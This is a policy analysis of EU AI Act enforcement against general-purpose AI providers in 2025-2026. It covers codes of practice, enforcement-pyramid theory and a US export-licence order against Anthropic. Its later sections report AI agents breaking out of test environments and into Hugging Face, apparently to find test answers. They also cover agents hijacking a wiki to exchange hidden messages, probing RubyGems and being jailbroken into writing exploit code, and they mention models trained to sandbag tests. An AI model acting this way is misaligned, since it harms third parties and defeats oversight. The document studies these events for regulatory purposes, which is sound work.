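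The signatures show that most large Western providers preferred this code to explaining their own methods, with common rules as a possible alternative. They do not show that the prospect of common rules made the text stricter, because nobody can observe the code that the same companies would have accepted without it. The co-chair's claim that the code's timely completion proves the Act sets the right incentives is therefore too strong. The Commission evidently thought the approach worth repeating. A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, appeared on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, as the law firm Reed Smith reports.

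### What "general validity" would have done to Meta

Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", an option between leaving the code voluntary and writing its own rules. The Act never specified what this meant for a company that had refused to sign.

On the strict reading, which the co-chair favours, a code with general validity becomes the only standard by which any provider can show compliance. Meta could still have declined to sign, but it could not have used other methods to show compliance. The best argument for this reading is that the additional formal act would have been pointless unless it changed something for non-signatories, since signatories could already rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had found adequate. The co-chair recognises that this would be far-reaching, and suggests that the Commission should have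 given general validity only to a code that had proved itself and had no adequate alternative.

On the milder reading, general validity would have given the code a firmer legal status without removing providers' alternatives to it. Articles 53 and 55 let providers that don't follow a code show other adequate means of compliance, and they made no exception for codes with general validity. Recital 117, an explanatory note at the front of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, extends that choice to providers that simply prefer not to rely on a code. Providers may also depart from common specifications, which the Commission writes itself, if their own solution is at least equivalent. It would be odd if a text by 13 outside experts bound them more tightly. The milder reading seems better, though a court could have gone either way. Christoph Winter, who directs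 the Institute for Law & AI and edits a legal commentary on the Act, has said that many of its most important provisions on GPAI models allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

The question is now mostly historical because the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted the Commission's power to grant codes general validity. In recital 41, the European Union reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary, since following a code creates no presumption of compliance. Providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

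On the strict reading, the deletion took away the Commission's power to turn a tested code into a standard for everyone without drafting anything new. The Commission must now either leave the code voluntary or write common rules from scratch. On the milder reading, the loss is small.

The Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for assessing whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously the AI Office and the Board assessed this together, so the member states, which are represented on the Board, have lost their equal say. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so officials who helped to produce a code will still be close to the decision on its adequacy.

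### Can the Commission still write common rules?

Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, allows common rules if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate after assessing it. Since the code was finished by then and the assessment was favourable, a provider could argue that the power has expired.

Recital 117 supports that argument because it ties both situations to the time when the Act becomes applicable, which suggests a one-off safeguard to prevent a gap at the start. On this view, the Commission had to either accept or replace the code in August 2025, and it accepted it.

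The text of Article 56(9) fits the opposite view better. Grammatically, the date of 2 August 2025 applies only to the failure to finish a code. The other condition has no date and refers to an assessment under paragraph 6, which requires regular monitoring of whether codes achieve their objectives. It would be strange to require the Commission to keep checking a code but give it no remedy if the code turned out to be poor. Recitals help to interpret EU legislation but cannot override its articles. When legislators amended Article 56 in July 2026, they deliberately removed powers they thought unnecessary but kept this one, although the code had been adequate for almost a year.

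That last point is weaker than it looks, because the legislators may have overlooked paragraph 9, which still refers to an assessment by the AI Office although the amended paragraph 6 gives that task to the Commission. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), on representatives in the EU, almost certainly in error for Article 55(2).

The Commission can therefore probably still write common rules, but only if it first finds the code inadequate. Its next opportunity may be the code's revision, which it expects at least every two years. If providers used the revision to remove most of the safety commitments, the Commission could reject the new version and write common rules. Common rules would be much harder to justify simply because Meta had not signed, since one company's refusal does not make the code inadequate.

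The Commission would also have to submit common rules to a committee of national officials, which can reject them by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with 65 percent of the EU's population. Under the general law on such committees, the Commission may not adopt a measure that concerns the health or safety of people if there is no qualified majority for or against it. This might well apply to rules on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission would then need a qualified majority in favour. France, Germany and Italy, which proposed codes instead of law in 2023, have nearly half of the EU's population and could prevent that majority with one more state.

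Common specifications could take years, because the Commission can write them only after it has asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsatisfactory. The threat of common rules was strongest as August 2025 approached and no code existed. Since then, the more important threat has been that the AI Office will enforce the duties themselves against individual companies.

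### What studies of self-regulation have found

Much of the evidence on self-regulation comes from environmental policy, where researchers can measure pollution. It supports the idea that the threat of binding rules matters, but gives less reason for optimism about what the threat achieves.

In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert examined why the European plastics and paper industries had made voluntary environmental agreements, and found that the prospect of legislation was an important incentive. The makers of PVC, a common plastic, presented a ten-year programme in March 2000, months before the Commission published a paper on possible measures against the environmental damage PVC causes. The industry later set a target of recycling 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010 and, by its own count, reached about 260,000. This does not prove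 that the prospect of legislation was responsible, because the study covered only two industries and the researchers could not observe what either would have done without it. Campaigns by environmental groups were also pushing companies to act.

A larger test comes from the American chemical industry, whose programme had no real sanctions. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose codes its members were required to follow. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used official data on toxic releases to follow about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, comparing each facility's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Members of the programme improved more slowly than other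 companies, and dirtier companies were more likely to join.

Members and non-members may differ in ways that the data behind this finding do not capture. In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to address this problem by comparing participants' plants with statistically similar plants of other companies, using data on almost 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. Participants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, was about 16 percent higher. The two studies, which used different methods, both indicate that Responsible Care did little for the environment in its first decade and may have helped weak performers look better. Members may also have felt less pressure from regulators once they had joined.

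In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that looked for its own violations and reported them could receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel asked which of the facilities that committed to this self-policing went on to comply better.

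Facilities kept their commitments more often if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less often if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that a threat can weaken a company's own motivation to do the right thing, so that it does only the minimum needed to end the threat. Selection might also explain part of the result, since regulators tend to threaten the companies they trust least. The study controlled for past compliance and found that facilities with a poor record were much less likely to keep their promises, but statistical controls rarely remove such differences completely.

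These findings are compatible because Héritier and Eckert asked why industries make commitments, whereas Short and Toffel asked whether companies keep them. The threat of binding rules may lead an industry to make commitments, but those commitments may have little effect unless companies are closely observed.

This is awkward for the GPAI code, at least for its first year. The companies signed under the threat of common rules, and until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel them to answer questions about what they were doing. Since then it has been able to monitor them closely, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that it should do so routinely, including for signatories with a good reputation. The comparison is imperfect because the threats in their study concerned particular facilities, while common rules would have applied to every provider. Inspectors can also measure a facility's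 emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how well a laboratory has assessed a model's dangers.

### How AI companies kept their pledges to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. No law enforced them, and nobody in government had the job of checking.

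Because the wording was vague, the researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taken word for word from the text. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, making 480 judgements in total. A company earned a point for each question where its documents supported a yes.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing.

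These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have protected its weights well and scored zero because it published nothing about it. Companies can have good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of security measures would help thieves. Some companies on the list hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. A low score therefore does not establish that a company broke its promise. The leading laboratories might also have done the same testing without the commitments, so a high score does not show that the promise changed anything.

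Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments should specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role and come with public reports. A report six months after signing, for example, could state what the company had done about each commitment and what it would have done anyway. The EU code does better on the first two points, because it is far more detailed and its safety chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It is less clearly better on public reporting, because signatories give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs. Publication can itself influence developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

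Responsible Care and the White House pledges had little or no threat behind them, so their weak results don't show whether a code backed by a real threat works. The closest precedent is another European code, which was purely voluntary at first and gained legal backing while companies were already using it.

### The disinformation code, 2018 to 2025

In April 2018 the Commission asked online platforms to agree on a code against disinformation and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed that autumn. They promised, among other things, to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. Unlike today's GPAI providers, they had no legal duty underlying the code, so a company that ignored it faced only the Commission's general warning.

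The Commission reviewed the code in September 2020. It found that platforms applied the commitments inconsistently and incompletely across countries, that common definitions were lacking, and that some problems were inherent in self-regulation. Three months later it proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The threat was therefore real, but the new duties did not apply to the largest platforms until August 2023, more than five years after the warning.

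The code was revised in June 2022, while the law was pending. The new version had 34 signatories and contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, far more than the original. This supports the theory, since companies had reason to shape the text by which regulators might later judge them. But signatories did not have to accept every measure. Each chose the ones relevant to its services and could later change its selection.

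In May 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, left the code. In February 2025 the Commission and the DSA's board of national regulators endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest signatory platforms keep their commitments. In the months before that date, several platforms reduced their commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, found that platforms had signed up to almost a third fewer measures than in 2022, with fact-checking among the areas cut most. Some of the cuts probably had political causes, since Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. But companies also had a legal reason to promise less, because auditors would be checking whether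 they kept their promises.

GPAI providers may react in the same way now that the AI Office can enforce the rules, and the easiest time to do so would be during the revision of their code. They would gain less than the platforms did, because a platform that dropped fact-checking from its commitments often had no specific duty to provide it, while a provider that abandons the code's incident deadlines must still report serious incidents without undue delay.

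Twitter's departure shows how important the statute behind a code is. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, warned the company that its obligations would remain, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million under the DSA. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The DSA imposed duties on X in all three areas, whether or not it had stayed in the code.

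## Stepping up against a provider: the enforcement pyramid and its triggers

The Commission fined X almost two years after opening proceedings against it. In the meantime, it had demanded information from the company and sent it preliminary findings. Many regulators work like this, starting with mild measures and moving to harsher ones if a company does not respond. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory behind this practice, the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

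### How the pyramid should work

The base of the pyramid is persuasion, which should settle most cases. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, the levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company resists, and moves back down when it cooperates.

Escalating slowly also helps the regulator find out why a company broke a rule, which officials often can't tell at the start. Some companies misunderstood the rule and need only a letter, while others break it because doing so is profitable. Persuasion alone won't stop the second group, but punishing everyone turns willing companies hostile, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies kept promises less often when they had made them under an explicit threat.

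The method works only if the regulator can see what a company does. Otherwise it will not know whether persuasion has worked. The regulator also needs steps between a warning and the final sanction, and companies must believe that it would use that sanction.

The last two conditions are connected, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that ignoring a safety demand would save a provider €100 million. The regulator can either write letters or take the model off the market, which would cost the provider €2 billion. But withdrawal would also cut off thousands of European businesses, so the provider sees only a 2 percent chance that officials would do it. Its expected loss from defiance is €40 million, so it ignores the demand. Doubling the sanction would raise the expected loss to only €80 million, and probably less, because officials would be more reluctant to use it.

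If the regulator also imposes a fine of €300 million in half of such cases, the expected loss from the fine alone is €150 million, so complying is cheaper. The fine also makes the threat of withdrawal more believable, since officials who have already fined a company without result can defend a drastic step in court. If the chance of withdrawal after an ignored fine rises to 20 percent, a provider that still refuses faces a further expected loss of €400 million. The EU has middle steps of this kind, but its top step, a request backed only by a fine, is weaker than the one in the example.

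The regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that the pyramid leaves too much out. A company may break a rule because it lacks the skill to comply or because of competitive pressure, and harsher sanctions do not directly fix either problem. Tit for tat also requires repeated contact, but many regulators deal with a given firm only once in several years. Returning to milder measures is hard after a bitter dispute, and a company that answers to several regulators may receive contradictory signals.

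The point about contact hardly applies to AI, because the AI Office deals with a few leading providers and talks to them constantly. The point about skill matters much more. If no laboratory yet knows how to contain a capable agent reliably, fining one will not give it that skill, although it might persuade the laboratory to run fewer dangerous tests until it learns. Baldwin and Black wanted regulators to consider, among other things, a firm's culture and how well the whole regime is performing. That is sensible advice, but it gives an official much less guidance than the pyramid does about what to do next.

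Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of large Australian firms about their dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. They looked at whether officials had become tougher or milder in response to a firm's conduct, and whether that went with better compliance and better attitudes. They found patchy support, with some sign of an effect on firms' behaviour and little on their attitudes. Firms reported both their treatment and their own compliance, so the results may be biased in their favour. The pyramid is a reasonable working method, but nobody has shown that it is the best one.

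### When the harm may come before the next step

The pyramid assumes that officials have time to see whether milder measures work before they escalate. In the EU, the Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to prepare its case before requesting any measure. But an AI agent can do damage within an hour, and strangers can copy a model's published weights on the day of release. Baldwin and Black thought that a regulator facing a possible catastrophe may have to go straight to the higher steps. Braithwaite himself has described starting at the base as a presumption that officials can override for good reason.

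It is harder to say when they should override it. Suppose that holding back a model for a month would cost its provider and users €150 million and remove the danger for that month, and that a disaster would cost €10 billion. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of disaster during the month would otherwise be above 1.5 percent. Nobody can currently tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance for a new model, so the calculation cannot settle a real case, but it does show that a small probability can justify a costly step if the harm is large enough.

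I think most regulators would call it a mistake to always start high on the enforcement pyramid with the most capable models, because companies would then have a strong reason to tell officials less.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew. Providers would soon stop being so open if every disclosure led to a ban.

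A better approach is to let the evidence decide where on the pyramid a case starts. A provider that has not published its training summary can get a letter. If a provider's agent has already broken out once, officials could immediately ask for a limited precaution while talks continue. For example, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. If a provider is about to publish the weights of a model that looks dangerous, only an immediate order can help, because stepping up enforcement after publication would be too late.

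### What lets the AI Office take the next step

Under the AI Act, a request for information hardly needs a trigger. The Commission can send one whenever it needs the answers to assess compliance. Other facts and findings open the way to stronger measures, or at least draw the AI Office's attention:

| Trigger | Where it comes from | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient information (Article 92) | The AI Office's view of a provider's answers | An evaluation of the model |
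| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Any of the powers, to assess the matter |
| Complaint (Article 89) | A downstream provider | No specific power, but grounds for an inquiry |
| Serious incident (Article 55) | The provider's own report | No specific power, but grounds for an inquiry |
| "Serious and substantiated" concern about systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation | A request to reduce the risk |

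None of these triggers obliges the AI Office to act, even when a provider files a mandatory report of a serious incident.

The AI Office also does not always have to take these steps in order. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate from documents to evaluations to measures. That is right for checking ordinary compliance, where the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information it gathered was insufficient. For models with systemic risk, however, it may also run an evaluation to investigate such a risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert, so it need not wait for an alert or a poor answer.

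Article 93 sets a more specific condition for the middle step of the pyramid than for the top one. The Commission can request mitigation measures, such as a better filter, only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but it can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still require strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but a careful drafter would have put the strictest condition on the harshest request.

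The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. In August 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on these alerts to investigate possible breaches during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could issue an alert during the first ten months of the providers' duties. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on losses of control over models, according to the Commission. The Commission has not announced any alert since.

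Only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaint tool does not cover the duties of GPAI providers, and that a downstream provider must identify itself and submit a signed form. Few companies will want to sign a complaint against a supplier their own product depends on. A firm whose servers an agent has broken into has no formal right to complain about the model unless it also builds on that model, though it can still write to the AI Office. Employees and contractors of providers can report breaches anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, which may be the most useful channel because they see what happens before a model is released.

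Serious incidents are the least settled trigger. The Act defines them by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that misbehaves without doing measurable harm may fall outside the definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that future incidents may not be reportable. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel.

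### Should a trigger be automatic?

Every EU trigger leaves the decision to officials, so a provider cannot predict what a given fact will lead to, and officials can be pressured not to act. The alternative is to fix the consequence in advance. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described promises of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place". For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting that help before releasing the model.

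With commitments like this, people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, before anyone has a product at stake. These commitments also spare officials from having to prove a danger from scratch during a commercial launch. The EU's code already contains a mild version, in which signatories promise to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

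The weak point of an automatic halt is the test that triggers it. Suppose that developers release 20 leading models a year, two of which have a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On average it will stop 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones a year, so half of the halts will be mistakes. If some developers then learn to train their models to do badly on the test, and it catches only 45 percent of the dangerous ones, it will stop 0.9 dangerous models for every 1.8 harmless ones. Better tests would help, and a short halt may be tolerable even when it is a false alarm, but error rates like these would make it hard to defend a rule that turned a test score directly into a long ban.

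An if-then promise can also fail because wording that looked precise when written proves ambiguous when applied. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex at that risk level without them. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the group had misread the framework and that a high cyber rating alone does not require the extra safeguards. OpenAI also conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The ambiguity has legal consequences because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

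Tying consequences to what companies disclose has another drawback. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Applied as an automatic rule, this would reward the company that never looked for the danger, though it is hard to fault as a moral view.

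It seems best to make the less burdensome steps automatic and leave the more burdensome ones to judgement. A test result above an agreed level, or a confirmed escape, could oblige the AI Office to open an evaluation or to publish its reasons for not doing so by a fixed date. Officials would still decide whether to request a withdrawal. The AI Office must already answer a national authority that suspects a breach within four months, but it has no comparable deadline for answering its own scientific panel.

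### The first four months of enforcement in the EU

The AI Office began at the base of the pyramid, with the compliance dialogues that the European Commission calls a "first tool of choice". A group of researchers and civil-society organisations wanted it to start more firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years and that officials should not wait for a major incident before acting (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

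In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test it was taking. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected test environments that were meant to be isolated to the internet. The AI Office did not yet have its powers, so it could only ask the companies to explain.

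**Requests for information.** Mätzler, a lawyer for some of the providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which appeared that weekend, according to *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026).

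Some of the requests concerned model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second group alone, whereas Borak gives a similar number for all the requests. Either way, the AI Office treated companies much as the pyramid recommends. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet talking to the Office informally.

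As a result, a company that had ignored the dialogues received a formal demand about its training data, while OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company, was still in informal talks. The Office was responding more to how cooperative a company was than to how much harm its model might do. The theory prescribes this at the outset, but Baldwin and Black's criticism is also strongest here.

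**Incident reports.** In September the AI Office learned how little it could see of incidents at providers. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, says OpenAI did not report the wiki case. The Commission's confirmation is stronger evidence because it came from a named spokesperson, and a late report might explain the disagreement.

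On 11 September other researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, so it may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Fining it for not reporting would raise another difficulty, because the duty to report applied in May but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. The Commission could answer that the duty did not lapse and that OpenAI still had not reported after that date.

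People outside OpenAI and the AI Office brought both of these cases to light. The pyramid requires a regulator that can see what companies do, and this condition was therefore only partly met. The AI Office can demand any record a provider keeps, but it has to know there is something to ask about.

On the day the RubyGems findings appeared, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and then raised the possibility of recalling models. This was the first time the Commission had mentioned the top of its enforcement pyramid in connection with particular incidents. The threat did not fit the case very well, because a recall removes a product and the failures lay in how the companies ran their tests. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released,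 so there was nothing to recall. Pandit adds that a provider can simply say it has shut down one model and now uses another.

Whether the Act covers a model still in testing is also disputed. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. Such an escape would then be a separate trigger, though no article of the Act mentions it. This probably explains why, according to Bloomberg, the Commission later asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

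By 9 October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office had judged these insufficient. The escalation closely followed the theory of the pyramid, moving from conversation to voluntary documents to a compulsory request in about ten weeks from Anthropic's disclosure. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although several news reports called this an investigation.

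It still had not done so on 4 December. It has also not announced an evaluation of a model under Article 92, a request for measures or a fine. An executive at the software company Veeam had predicted to Help Net Security that corrective orders would outnumber major fines in the first year, and so far there have been none of either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since about 10 September, with the companies' consent. This is still progress, because in May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The new powers may have made Anthropic more willing, but the American export controls of June also delayed access for a time, and their removal might explain the change equally well.

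The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Regnier maintains the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced providers to give information to regulators, though he declined to give details. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, see gaps in the law. It is too early to conclude that the AI Office is timid, because four months is a short time to build a case that will stand up in court, and the closest precedent moved at a similar speed.

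### How the Digital Services Act was enforced at first

The DSA gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms, whose duties began on 25 August 2023. The Commission sent X a formal request for information on 12 October and opened proceedings on 18 December, 115 days after the duties began. For the AI Office, the same 115 days ended on 25 November 2026. If Bloomberg's sources are right that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will begin in December or January, the AI Office will have taken only a few weeks longer to open proceedings, though it sent its first requests for information sooner.

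The steps after that took much longer. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. In January 2025 members of the European Parliament pressed for faster action, and Virkkunen replied that the Commission needed "decisions that stand in court", as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission fined X in December 2025. Christoph believes that the early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously, which is plausible but hard to measure. But within weeks of its fine, X faced a new DSA investigation over sexualised images made with Grok.

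The TikTok Lite case went very differently. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risk beforehand. On 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made that commitment binding.

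The threat worked because suspending a new programme in two countries would have upset few people, so TikTok had good reason to believe that the Commission would do it. The AI Office could look for similar targets that a provider can give up without losing its main product, such as a particular kind of cybersecurity test or an agent's access to the internet. The Commission can also make a GPAI provider's commitments binding, provided they concern a systemic risk.

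The DSA team has also used the lower steps routinely. In March 2024 it sent Microsoft a request about the risks of the generative AI features in its Bing search engine. Nine weeks later it sent a legally binding one, a move that the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes as stepping up enforcement. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and the autumn of 2025, most of them about protecting children online. When enforcement actions are this frequent, a company need not read a request as an accusation, and officials can take a case no further without much embarrassment. Christoph recommended in May 2026 that the AI Office send requests to every signatory of the code for much the same reason.

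X's fine concerned matters, such as its advertising archive, that officials could check against fairly specific duties. The harder question of whether X had done enough about illegal content was still open. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, its first fine is more likely to be for failing to publish a summary of training data than for losing control of an AI agent.

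## Escalation without a statute: the United States in 2026

The AI Office took about ten weeks to move from asking Anthropic questions to formally requesting documents. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went from asking the same company for help to issuing an order that took two of its models offline, in a matter of hours by one White House official's account. Congress had passed no law on the safety of general-purpose models. The department instead used its power over exports, ten days after President Trump set up a formally voluntary scheme.

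### A voluntary scheme for models that can hack

The federal government had tried binding duties before, when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and his administration promised not to interfere with the industry.

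The Trump administration began to reconsider its approach in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory a testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which let companies decide whether to participate.

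*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives a leading role to the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Developers can ask whether a model will qualify, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

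Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. The public may therefore wait longer than the 30 days that news reports usually describe. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 12 days before its public release, the public would wait six weeks.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Another clause provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the promise. As De Mooy explains, an executive order cannot create a licensing regime by itself and can only draw on powers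 that Congress has already granted.

On 8 June, Heath (2026) criticised the order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the government demonstrated the extent of that discretion.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

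At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it proceeded without one. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the demand extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

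Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, which Lutnick had not demanded. The letter would have hurt a company that already verified nationality much less, because that company could have kept serving Americans.

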